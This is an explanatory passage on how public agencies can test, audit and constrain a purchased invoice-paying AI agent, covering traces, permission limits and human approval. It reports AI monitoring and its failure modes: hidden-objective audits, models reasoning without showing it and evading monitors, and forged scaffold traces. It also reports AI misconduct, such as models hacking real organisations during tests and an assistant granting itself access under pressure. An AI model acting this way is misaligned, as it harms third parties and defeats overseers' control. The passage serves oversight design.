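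The share of planted errors in a trial affects how many of them the clerks catch. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searching cluttered images for a tool missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. A trial in which half the agent's decisions are wrong would therefore make the clerks look much more careful than they will be in service. Planting errors in about 2% of invoices is more realistic, but the trial then needs many more invoices.

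Clerks also know when a trial is under way and may be more careful for a few weeks. They can come to trust the agent too much as it builds a good record, so the agency should keep planting errors after the trial ends. The false invoices can list a bank account that the agency controls, so that it gets back any money paid.

### Comparing the test with service

The best check on an acceptance test is to compare its results with what happens afterwards. The agency can start with a month-long parallel trial, in which the clerks process about 3,300 incoming invoices as usual and the agent processes the same ones. The scaffold records the agent's decisions without paying anyone. The tasks are completely representative, and the answers can't have leaked because they don't exist yet. The clerks should decide before they see the agent's answer, and a second officer can settle the cases where clerk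 and agent disagree.

Once the agent makes payments, the agency can have officers recheck a random sample. Suppose the agent made 3 errors on 600 invoices in the acceptance test and 12 on 600 in service. If the true error rates were equal, at least 12 of the 15 errors would occur in service only about 2% of the time. The agency would have good reason to look for a difference between the test and service.

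The agency can compare some of the agent's behavior in the test and in service without knowing the right answer for each invoice. It can count how often the agent searches the branch offices when the main warehouse is short, how many steps it takes, and how often it refuses to pay. If the agent searched the branch offices in 98% of such cases in the test but in only 80% in service, something has changed, even if no one has found a wrong payment. These counts take little work if the scaffold records every search. They can also differ because the invoices have changed, so the agency should compare similar invoices.

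A comparison with service also has weaknesses. The parallel trial cannot show how suppliers will react to the agent, because the agent's decisions do not yet affect them. Neither the trial nor the later rechecks can reveal very rare failures, or behaviour that depends on circumstances that have not arisen yet. By the time a sample of real payments shows that the acceptance test was wrong, the agency may already have lost money.

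## What can an auditor establish, and with how much access?

If an agency finds that its agent behaves differently in service, or that a payment went wrong, an auditor can work out what happened only from the records that the agency and its suppliers have kept. Before it signs the contract, the agency therefore has to decide what it may later need to prove.

### Five kinds of access

An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs to a system and observe the outputs. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argued that auditors also need white-box access, to the model's weights and internal activity, and "outside-the-box" access, to information about how the developer built, tested and deployed the system. The table adds documents and traces, which matter more to most buyers, and applies all five kinds of access to the invoice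 agent.

| Access | Claims it can confirm | Claims it can refute | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor documents | What the vendor promised, and for which version | Claims that the vendor's own documents contradict | Whether the descriptions are true |
| Queries | The failure rate on invoices like those tested | "The agent never does this", with one counterexample | Failures whose trigger nobody tried |
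| Traces and logs | What happened in particular runs, if an independent record agrees | A claim about every run, with one violation | Actions that no record captured |
| Model internals | That the weights in service are the ones the agency tested | That training removed an ability, if the auditor can bring it back | Errors in the scaffold, and the decision on the next invoice |
| Developer's records and staff | Which tests the developer ran and which weaknesses it knew about | That the developer knew of no problem | Problems that the developer never looked for |

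An exercise at Anthropic supports the case for deeper access. Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to pursue a goal it would not reveal, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with the weights and the training data found the goal. The fourth, which could only query the model, did not. This was a small experiment with one planted goal. The successful teams also relied heavily on the training data, so the result doesn't show that the weights alone would have been enough.

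### What vendors volunteer

Documents are the easiest evidence to obtain. The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 US public bodies, asks AI vendors to complete a "FactSheet" of 23 open-ended questions. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) scored 39 completed FactSheets on a three-point scale and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies.

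Vendors were best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 FactSheets got the top mark for this. 22 got the bottom mark on training data, with answers such as "collected with proprietary methods". 21 gave no performance results, although 18 of those mentioned a way of measuring performance. Some vendors gave a figure, such as 90% accuracy in internal testing, but a reader could not tell what the test contained. None of the reported results came from a public dataset.

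The interviews suggest several reasons why vendors did not disclose more. Vendors expected competitors to obtain their answers through public records requests. Many had built their products on another company's model and did not know how that company had trained it. Some treated the FactSheet as advertising, since the coalition publishes completed ones in a searchable registry. Vendors might disclose more in a confidential annex to a contract. Kuehnert and colleagues scored how much the vendors disclosed, not whether it was true, so the FactSheets could be worse evidence than the scores imply.

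According to TAIRC's *A Minimum Viable Evidence Package for Public-Sector AI Procurement*, OMB memorandum M-26-04 sets minimum documentation for federal purchases of language models, including an acceptable-use policy and a model, system or data card. A model card does not cover the scaffold, tools and instructions that the agency is also buying. TAIRC therefore recommends a dated record that connects the vendor's general documents to the exact configuration the agency evaluated.

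Even a precise figure can mislead. Zhao, who proposed the idea of an auditable claim, gives an example from a benchmark for tools that detect agents with more permissions than they need. One set of rules scored 0.654 on a scale from 0 to 1, but flagging every agent scored 0.601. The rules' scores ranged from 0.411 to 0.961 across six data sources, and on two of them the rules did slightly worse than flagging every agent. A buyer should ask for separate scores on each source, alongside the scores of a trivial method, such as flagging every agent.

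### What outcomes show when the vendor's logic stays secret

An auditor who cannot look inside a system can still learn a lot from its results. Barcelona's public employment agency used a vendor's platform to search for job candidates, and neither the agency nor its auditor could see how the platform matched or ranked people. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) analysed about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies from 2017 to 2022.

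Men and women did equally well overall, but for jobs with mid-range salaries, women reached the shortlist at about 79% of the men's rate. That result refutes a claim that the process treated men and women alike at every salary level.

It does not show whether the platform's ranking or the staff's choices caused the difference. The platform kept no record of the candidates it left out, and the agency's staff did not record their search terms or their reasons for rejecting candidates. So even if the vendor had revealed its ranking method, the auditor could not have separated its effect from that of the staff's choices. The agency could have kept some of the missing records itself, without any concession from the vendor.

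The payment log could show a similar pattern for the invoice agent, such as refusals of 6% of foreign suppliers' invoices and 2% of domestic ones. The auditor would also need the traces and the original files to find out whether the agent misread foreign documents or the foreign invoices had more errors.

### The developers' case for secrecy

Developers reply that deep access is risky for them and for the public. Anyone who copied a model's weights could run it without paying and remove its safeguards. Integrators also have secrets to protect, and one vendor told Kuehnert and colleagues that its methods were "our edge". US policy largely reflects this argument. M-26-04 advises agencies, where practicable, not to compel vendors to disclose sensitive technical material such as weights.

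Auditors can also cause harm. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* reports that in 2026 a private evaluator, Irregular, accidentally gave models from Anthropic and OpenAI internet access during tests, and some of the models hacked real organisations. In July, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked a real open-source software project during an AISI test. In these cases the evaluators failed to contain a model and no weights leaked, but a developer could reasonably ask how well an auditor would protect its weights.

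Secrecy is a better reason to control how an auditor sees sensitive material than to refuse access altogether. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests showing the most sensitive material to a few members of the audit team, on the developer's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could also analyse material that nobody outside the company may read and pass on only its conclusions.

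For the invoice agent, the developer's list of known weaknesses, its test results on similar tasks, and a dated history of changes would be more useful than the weights, which are probably not worth a long negotiation. An auditor might learn more from an hour with the engineer who maintains the scaffold than from any of these, so the contract should give the auditor a right to interview staff.

### What a silent record means

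An auditor can use records to settle a claim only if the parties have first agreed on the policy, the period, the records and the rule for deciding, as Zhao recommends. Suppose the agency claims that a clerk approved every payment above $25,000 in March before the agent made it. The auditor then finds a $37,200 payment with no matching approval.

If the approval log is complete for that period, it contradicts the claim. If the agency lost that afternoon's log when it moved its data to a new server, the approval may have existed, and the claim is undecidable unless another payment violates it. Zhao would have the auditor name the missing record and report its loss as a separate finding rather than as a violation.

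Zhao also proves that some records can never support such a claim. Suppose the agent made 900 large payments in March and the scaffold's log shows an approval for each. If the agent had made one more payment, which nobody approved and the scaffold did not log, the log would be the same but the claim would be false rather than true. An auditor who reads only that log therefore cannot tell whether the claim is true. One proven violation refutes the claim, but supporting it requires a record that would have revealed any violation.

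From this, Zhao derives three conditions for supporting a claim about an agent:

- **Coverage.** Something outside the agent's control has to record every relevant action. For payments, the bank's statement or the payment system's log would do.
- **Approval of the details.** The record must show that a person approved this amount to this account. A click on "approve" in the agent's own chat window shows only that someone clicked.
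- **Completeness as well as integrity.** A digital signature can show that nobody has changed the entries in a log, but not that the log has every entry. In Zhao's example, an agent's signed log passes every check and lists three emails, while the mail server shows four.

In the last case, the auditor can't tell who sent the fourth email, because people may have used the agent's account. An agency can avoid that problem by giving the agent its own account on every system it uses.

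Zhao invented the records in these examples for teaching and has not tested the method on a real agent. The proofs also assume that the independent record is accurate. They are still a good guide to what a contract should require, because they show which records an auditor needs, however careful the audit.

Zhao leaves open who should bear the loss when a record lacks the needed evidence, but a contract can settle that in advance. For example, it could require the vendor to refund the disputed payment if the vendor had a duty to keep a trace and cannot produce it. The audit verdict would still be "undecidable", but the vendor would have a strong reason to keep its records.

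### Who writes the trace

The scaffold normally writes the trace, and the integrator controls the scaffold. An auditor who relies on the trace is therefore trusting the integrator, which may owe the agency money. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang et al., 2026) examined 16 widely used agent frameworks and found that none kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that ran the agent.

Traces can mislead even when nobody intends it. SWE-agent, a popular scaffold, accepts only one tool call at a time. If the model sent three in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply and prompted the model again, but recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of tests, this or a similar fault left gaps in 19 of 28 traces, though each of the 19 read like a complete account.

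A common safeguard is a hash chain, in which each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the one before, so that changing an entry later breaks the chain. Dai and colleagues added one to a scaffold and then made the scaffold write false records as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs, because it detects only changes made after an entry is written.

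Careful reading also missed many altered traces. Three AI models read traces of programming tasks and correctly named the underlying fault in 74% to 91% of runs, so the traces were clearly useful. But when the researchers altered one item in each of 115 traces, the reader that best distinguished altered copies from originals flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. Groups of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the originals.

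If 50 of 1,000 traces had such alterations, the best reader would catch about 25 of them and wrongly flag about 48 of the others, so about two-thirds of its flags would be wrong.

A second record worked much better. In a log the scaffold could not reach, the researchers recorded everything that passed between the scaffold and the model, and every program the scaffold started. Simple software then looked for items that appeared in only one of the two records. In a test with rules fixed beforehand, the software found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms about fabricated entries on 84 unaltered traces.

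A log of the model's traffic is not always enough to expose a false trace. The researchers also built a scaffold that told the model a failed software test had passed, so the conversation log contained the same false result as the trace. Only the separate record of the program's result revealed the failure, and it did so in all 11 cases. Similarly, if an invoice scaffold gave its model a false delivery note, an auditor could not detect this by comparing the trace with the model's messages, but could by checking the warehouse database.

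The experiments used programming tasks of at most seven minutes, so the detection rates may not apply to invoice processing. Checking the agent's activity against outside records should still work, because an invoice agent has to use systems that other organisations run. The company that hosts the model may keep copies of the messages, and in one set of runs the model provider's copies of all 708 calls matched the researchers' log exactly. The agency runs the supplier register and the warehouse database, so it can log every search the agent makes there without asking the vendor for anything.

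### What written reasoning adds

Many traces also contain the model's written reasoning, which can help with the question auditors most want answered, why the agent did what it did. An auditor who reads "the branch offices probably have the rest, so I will pay" has found a fault that the list of actions might not reveal. But models have become better at working without writing their reasoning down.

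In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, an AISI study published on 2 December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. AISI used mathematics problems to test how much a model can do without showing its working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about six minutes.

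Checking one invoice against a contract and three delivery notes is probably easier than a 40-minute competition problem, so a current model may be able to reach its decision on the chairs without writing anything about it. An auditor should therefore not treat a lack of suspicious written reasoning as evidence that nothing suspicious happened.

AISI also asked models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to keep doing so over tens of thousands of words. The models were following explicit instructions, and AISI gave no figure for how often anything similar happens in ordinary use.

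A model's explanation of its own behaviour may be wrong. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the July incident in simulations. The model often concluded on invalid grounds that the people it was attacking were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would hurt real people. An auditor who relied on the model's stated reasoning would have recorded the attacks as an honest mistake.

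Plausible reasoning can make a reviewer less effective. In a simulation described in Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records in which GPT-6 Astra had broken a rule. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI did not publish the number of records or explain the difference, and other experiments have found that reading the reasoning helps. People may be persuaded in the same way. Researchers at Oxford and SaferAI warn that reviewers of AI-written code tend to accept the agent's account of its own work, according to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026).

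An auditor can guard against this by reading the actions and reaching a provisional view before reading the reasoning. The reasoning is most useful as a source of leads. For example, if a delivery note appears in it, the auditor can look for the note.

### A disputed payment

Suppose the agent paid the full $37,200 for the 120 chairs, and two months later the branch office reports that its ten chairs never arrived. The agency wants to recover the $3,100 it paid for them. It may have a claim against the supplier, depending on whether the chairs arrived, and another against the contractor, depending on whether the agent made the required checks.

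GSA's clause would give the agency a summary of the steps the system recorded, which might include the line "searched branch offices, found delivery note for 10 units". The table compares this summary with the other evidence.

| Question | Summary of steps | Full trace | The agency's own records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the chairs arrive? | No evidence | At most, a copy of the delivery note | The original note, and the branch's stock count |
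| Did the agent search the branch offices? | The contractor's word | The contractor's word, with search terms that the auditor can check | The database's log of searches |
| What did the search find? | Perhaps one line | The text that the scaffold says it returned | The delivery records as they stood that day |
| Why did the agent pay? | No evidence | Written reasoning, which may be wrong | No evidence |

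The summary is of little use against the supplier, because that dispute is about chairs. Against the contractor, it is strong evidence of a fault if it lists no search of the branch offices, because the contractor had no reason to leave out a search that would have helped its case. The search could still be missing from the summary for an innocent reason, as SWE-agent's missing entries show. If the summary does list a search, the agency has only the contractor's word that it took place.

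The auditor can settle the matter by checking the database log. If it shows that the agent's account searched the branch records at 3.12 p.m. and received a delivery note, the agent worked correctly and the note was probably false. If the log is complete and shows no such search, the contractor's record is wrong, unless the agent had another way to reach the data. The summary is useful in both cases, because the auditor can see from it in a minute which log to check and for what time.

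The auditor can also run the same file through the same version of the agent 50 times, with a dummy payment tool and the records as they stood on the day of the payment. If the agent skips the search in ten runs, the agency has good evidence of a general weakness. But the reruns can't show what happened that day, and the auditor can do them only if the vendor has kept that version.

### Choosing and paying the auditor

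The agency could do the audit itself. Its officers know what a false delivery note looks like, and its databases provide the independent records. But the officials who chose the agent may not want to learn that it fails, and the Post Office's handling of Horizon shows how strongly an organisation can resist learning that its system is faulty. US federal agencies have inspectors general, internal watchdogs who also report to Congress and are better placed to investigate than the payment office.

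A private auditor may have more technical skill, but the company under audit usually chooses and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired their own pollution auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked a sample of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

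Measuring smoke is simpler than judging an AI agent, but auditors face much the same incentive in both. A procurement contract could copy most of the remedy by having the vendor pay a fixed audit fee, the agency choose the auditor, and a second auditor recheck a few of the findings. Brundage and colleagues also call for auditors to disclose their financial ties, and for a waiting period before people move between auditors and AI companies.

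As TAIRC points out, an independent tester can still produce a bad audit by choosing unrepresentative tasks or the wrong measure. Someone should ask who paid for the test, who designed it, and whether the designers understood the work.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit of a leading developer justifies. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the highest, they could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1, the best of current practice, as a baseline for leading AI companies in general, and level 2, with more access and less reliance on the company's statements, as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

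Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI and would gain from more demand for audits. The levels are still useful, because they would stop a vendor from presenting a short review of its own documents as a full audit. They help less in judging a single purchase. A level 2 audit could find that the model's developer has excellent security and honest safety reports, but the invoice agent might still skip the branch offices because of a fault in the integrator's scaffold.

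IEEE 3119-2025, a voluntary standard from the engineering association IEEE, sets out a process for public bodies that buy AI, from defining the problem and evaluating vendors to monitoring the contract. Following it would help an agency ask better questions and keep a record of the answers. But the standard is for the buyer's process, so compliance is not evidence that any particular agent works.

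### Public testing bodies

Governments could spread the cost of testing across agencies by testing each model once for all of them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the main American body that tests leading models. In August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release.

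CAISI's priorities are national and include protecting American AI from adversaries and tracking competition with China, according to a March presentation by NIST (2026). Passing every test that serves those aims would not establish that a model reads delivery notes correctly.

In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. The framework will help ordinary buyers, such as a payment office, only if the government shares at least a summary of the results with them.

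Voluntary access also lets the developer influence the terms. Exame reports that OpenAI temporarily asked AISI to use only OpenAI models to process the full reasoning of the models it was evaluating. AISI said this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. Models from one family may share blind spots, so AISI could have missed the faults it was looking for.

NIST's AI Technology Evaluation, launched in July 2026, could become more useful to buyers. Developers volunteer their models, and NIST tests them on data the developers cannot see, according to its road map (NIST 2026). This avoids the problem of a vendor keeping a copy of the agency's test invoices. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that researchers and subject experts can contribute their own datasets and tasks.

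The first three tasks involve image analysis, which would suit the federal emergency agency's model for assessing storm damage better than the invoice agent. NIST plans to add language tasks later. Several agencies could then pool difficult invoices, remove the private details, and let NIST run every vendor's model on them, though the agencies would still have to test the scaffolds themselves.

In August, NIST published a draft guide that sets out a four-stage method for organisations to design their own evaluations, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). The comment period closed on 6 October.

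## Which limits can be enforced outside the model?

Tests and audits provide evidence about how an agent behaves. An agency can also set up the surrounding systems to block forbidden actions, whatever the model outputs, because the model's tool calls take effect only when those systems carry them out. If the invoice agent issues a tool call to pay an account missing from the supplier register, the agency's payment system can check the register and reject the call.

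The agency then has to test the payment system rather than the model. A programmer can read the rule that looks up the account, and a tester can use a simple script to send the system forbidden requests. A few dozen well-chosen requests can check the rule, compared with the almost 30,000 clean runs needed to support the forbidden-action claim. The test result still holds after the model changes, and the model can't recognise the test because it isn't involved.

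The requests should include awkward cases, such as a payment one cent above the cap, two simultaneous payments that together exceed the daily total, and a request made while the register is offline. The payment system should reject the offline request.

The rule has to be somewhere the agent cannot change or ignore it. An instruction in the system prompt is not enough, because the model might ignore it. A rule in the scaffold is stronger, but the integrator could change it in an update, so the best place is the agency's own payment system. MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* reports that Felipe Fernandez of the security company Fortinet Federal similarly recommended putting controls outside both the agent and the model.

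### The main kinds of limit

In May 2026, six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain jointly advised organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks (Australian Signals Directorate, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, 2026). Paying invoices is not low-risk, but tight limits could make it much less dangerous.

The most basic limit is least privilege, which means giving the agent only the access its task requires. NIST's *Back to the Future* warns against letting agents borrow an employee's login, which makes it unclear who did what, and against long-lived keys, which work for anyone who obtains them. Permissions can be very narrow. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, an assistant requests access to company data, and each permission covers one request by one user for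 one dashboard and expires if unused. The invoice agent's permission could similarly cover one payment of $37,200 to one account.

The same article describes a test of an assistant built only to file requests. When a tester said that the dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the assistant tried to grant the access itself.

An allowed list names the tools, payees and network addresses the agent can use, and the system blocks everything else. This is safer than a list of forbidden actions, since nobody can think of every action that should be forbidden. Isolation applies the same idea to the agent's whole environment, which has no open internet connection and shares no storage with other systems. The six agencies also advise preventing agents from writing to their own logs.

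Spending and rate caps limit the damage from errors that get through. If the agent can pay out at most $1 million a day, and officers would notice a serious fault within three days, the agency can lose at most $3 million. This limit is crude, but the agency can calculate it without knowing anything about the model.

Finally, the system can stop the agent automatically, for example by suspending its login after several blocked payments. Undoing what the agent has already done is harder. A database administrator can restore an altered record, but the agency may be unable to recover a fraudulent payment once the fraudster has moved the money. The agency can give itself time to catch such payments by holding each payment for two working days. It normally has 30 days to pay an invoice, so the delay does little harm.

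### Run-time assurance in aviation

Aircraft engineers have a more developed version of this approach. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a training flight in May 2016 in which the student pilot of an F-16 fighter passed out during a tight turn. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected that the aircraft was about to crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

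In run-time assurance, a complex primary controller, which may be a person or a neural network, normally flies the aircraft. A simple monitor watches the aircraft's state and hands control to a backup when danger is close. Engineers verify the monitor and backup thoroughly, but don't have to verify the primary controller to the same standard. *Certified Control* (2021) describes a similar arrangement in the Boeing 777, where a second controller, based on the older and simpler 747, keeps the aircraft within the earlier design's limits while a complex main controller flies it.

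This is attractive to buyers of opaque systems because the monitor needs no information about how the primary controller works, and engineers don't have to repeat the safety verification when that controller changes. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) also treated the backup as opaque. They proved that their checks would prevent collisions in simulated groups of F-16s, even though the neural networks flying them sometimes gave unsafe commands.

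The method has two main conditions. The monitor must be able to measure whether the system is safe, and the backup must have time to act. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. It has not hit anything, but it can no longer avoid doing so. If the car brakes at a constant rate a, it is safe at speed v only while its distance d from the wall satisfies:

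> d ≥ v² / (2a)

A vehicle travelling at 100 miles an hour and braking hard, at 8 metres per second squared, takes about 125 metres to stop. The monitor therefore has to apply the brakes about 125 metres before the wall.

The measurements also have to be accurate, because an automatic intervention based on a false reading can itself cause a crash, as MCAS did. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that a monitor adds cost, complexity and new parts that can fail, and they advise against using one where a simple controller could do the whole job.

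### What office work lacks

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) excludes business systems that do not physically act, so its guidance on run-time assurance does not cover office agents. It also notes that defining the boundary of safe behaviour is a significant challenge, even for vehicles.

For the invoice agent, part of that boundary is easy to define: the payment system can check the amount, the account and the day's total, but not whether an invoice is genuine. There is also no warning sign like falling altitude, because a false invoice for $24,000 can look normal until the money is gone.

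Office work has an advantage over flying because most tasks can wait. An invoice can sit in a queue until a clerk, acting as the backup controller, reviews it. This works well as long as the queue stays short. But a pause can't undo harm already done, such as when an agent emails confidential bids to the wrong company.

An agency can also make more of the task measurable. *Certified Control* proposes having a complex controller assemble the evidence that its action is safe, so that a simple monitor only has to check that evidence. For the 120 chairs, the agent would submit the numbers of the three delivery notes with its payment request. The payment system would look up the notes, check that their quantities of 80, 30 and 10 add up to 120, and confirm that none of them had supported an earlier payment. The agent would have to search for the note at the branch office, but the system could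 check it in almost no time and would block the payment without it.

### The permission sheet

A permission sheet lists everything an agent can do and the system that enforces each limit. The one below is based on an assumed average invoice of $5,000, so the agent pays out about $800,000 on a normal day.

| Subject | Limit | Enforced by |
|---|---|---|
| Login | The agent's own, issued for one run and valid for 30 minutes | Agency login system |
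| Records | Can read invoices, contracts, delivery notes and the supplier register, but change none of them | Each database |
| Network | Can reach only these databases, the payment system and the model's host | Agency firewall |
| Payee | Only the account that the register lists for the supplier named in the contract | Payment system |
| Amount | Up to $25,000 alone, up to $100,000 with a clerk's approval, nothing above that | Payment system |
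| Proof | For goods, delivery notes that cover the full quantity and have not supported another payment | Payment system |
| Totals | 200 payments and $1 million a day, $50,000 a month per supplier without approval, and no more than the contract has left | Payment system |
| Release | Money leaves after two working days, and any payment officer can cancel it before then | Payment system |
| Stop | Login suspended after three blocked payments in an hour, or when any payment officer decides | Agency login system |

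Under these rules, the agent could not pay for the chairs without a clerk's approval, because $37,200 is above $25,000. The next table shows which harms the sheet rules out if the systems enforcing it still work as they did when the agency tested them.

| Harm | Ruled out? |
|---|---|
| One payment above $100,000 | Yes |
| Payment to an unlisted supplier or account | Yes, though the register itself could contain a fraudster's account |
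| Spending more than the contract has left | Yes |
| Paying twice for the same delivery | Yes, for goods with delivery notes |
| Paying for goods that never arrived | Only if the delivery notes are true |
| Paying a plausible but false invoice below $25,000 | No |
| Refusing a valid invoice | No |

Suppose a listed supplier of consultancy bills for 120 hours at $200 when its staff worked only 100. The sheet can't stop this payment, because the account is right, the $24,000 total is under the cap, and there is no delivery note to check. But a third such invoice in the same month would take the supplier above $50,000 and go to a clerk, which limits the loss. The agency still needs acceptance tests and later rechecks to find out how often the agent pays false invoices.

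The sheet also can't stop the agent from refusing valid invoices. Hobbs and colleagues similarly write that run-time assurance provides safety but not reliability.

### NIST's unfinished overlays

US agencies would normally take such limits from NIST's Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security controls for government systems. It already includes least privilege, separation of duties and protection of audit records. An overlay specifies which of the controls apply to one kind of system, and how.

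NIST began work on control overlays for AI in 2025 and plans separate ones for single agents and for groups of agents. Neither exists yet, even as a draft. According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, both are still "proposed use cases", and the most advanced document is an annotated outline for predictive AI from January 2026. The main change since then came in October, when NIST replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in the project's name after an executive order told agencies to use the new term.

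NIST's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), published on 27 October, sets out ten principles for how agents should identify themselves. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, they call for minimal, temporary and revocable access, and for a record of the agent's actions that it cannot alter. NIST concedes that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten. An agency that buys an agent now should therefore use the existing catalogue to write its own permission sheet into the contract, rather than simply require compliance with NIST's agent overlays.

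### How often do approvers catch errors?

The permission sheet relies on clerks for payments above $25,000, and recent studies suggest that people miss many errors in agents' work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with an AI agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a planted defect but passed the automatic checks. Participants knew that these checks covered only basic functions, yet they found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%).

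Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had caught the defect. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence that the work met every requirement at four or five out of five. Skilled programmers did better than beginners, but people with more experience of using agents did no better than those with less. The success rate ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, so an agency should not assume its clerks would catch 39% of bad payments.

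Seeing a task fail seemed to make participants more careful, but perhaps only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had visibly failed, and 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. The samples are small, but one warning probably will not keep a clerk alert all day.

Better approval screens may not make human review more reliable. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants often ran general checks that could not have revealed the defect. An approval screen could instead require a specific check, such as opening each delivery note and typing in the quantity.

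Too many approval requests make user review less effective. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents harming users' files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the actions were approved automatically, a setting some users turn on to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt did not make clear what the action would do. The reports cover only cases of harm, so they don't show how often review succeeds.

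*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending more actions to a tired reviewer can make a system less safe. Suppose simple rules flag the riskiest 10% of payments, which include 80% of the wrong ones. If clerks review only the flagged payments and catch 70% of the wrong ones they see, they stop 56% of all wrong payments. If they had to review every payment and their catch rate fell to 40%, they would stop only 40%.

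The staff time differs even more. If 5% of the 160 daily invoices are above $25,000, clerks have about eight to approve. At ten minutes each, that takes 80 minutes, whereas approving all 160 would take almost 27 hours.

Small differences in accuracy between agents can also have a large effect on this workload. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. For 40,000 invoices a year, the difference would be about 3,800 reviews. A buyer should therefore ask bidders how accurate their agents are and how much review they need.

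Federal officials disagree about how much human review is realistic. At an October conference covered by MeriTalk, Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection said a human must always be in the loop. Rudolf Rojas of the Agriculture Department doubted that agencies had the staff to involve someone at every step. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need to supervise agents while they work, because neither earlier tests nor a review of the final output will reliably catch their errors. An agent can complete 20 steps before a clerk has read the first few, which makes this kind of supervision difficult.

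A sensible compromise is to have software check every step and people approve only actions that are large or hard to reverse. Some developers already do something similar. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, asks for confirmation before actions with real consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites and declines some high-risk tasks, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). The six cyber agencies add that the designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. The approval should also require something the agent can't supply, such as the clerk's fingerprint or security key.

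### Objections to relying on limits

Staff may loosen the limits because they get in the way. The six agencies describe a hypothetical organisation that gives a procurement agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts "to reduce friction", and reviews the permissions only when it first deploys the agent. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, gains the agent's access, and approves payments without setting off an alert. The logs look normal because the approvals come from a trusted agent.

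An agency under pressure to loosen its limits can measure how much staff time each one takes. If the $25,000 cap sends 2,000 invoices a year to clerks, at ten minutes each, it takes about 333 hours a year. Managers can compare that with the losses the cap might prevent, and someone outside the payment office should have to sign off on any change. If the agency finds the workload too high, it can adjust the cap instead of removing it, for example by raising it only for suppliers with a long record.

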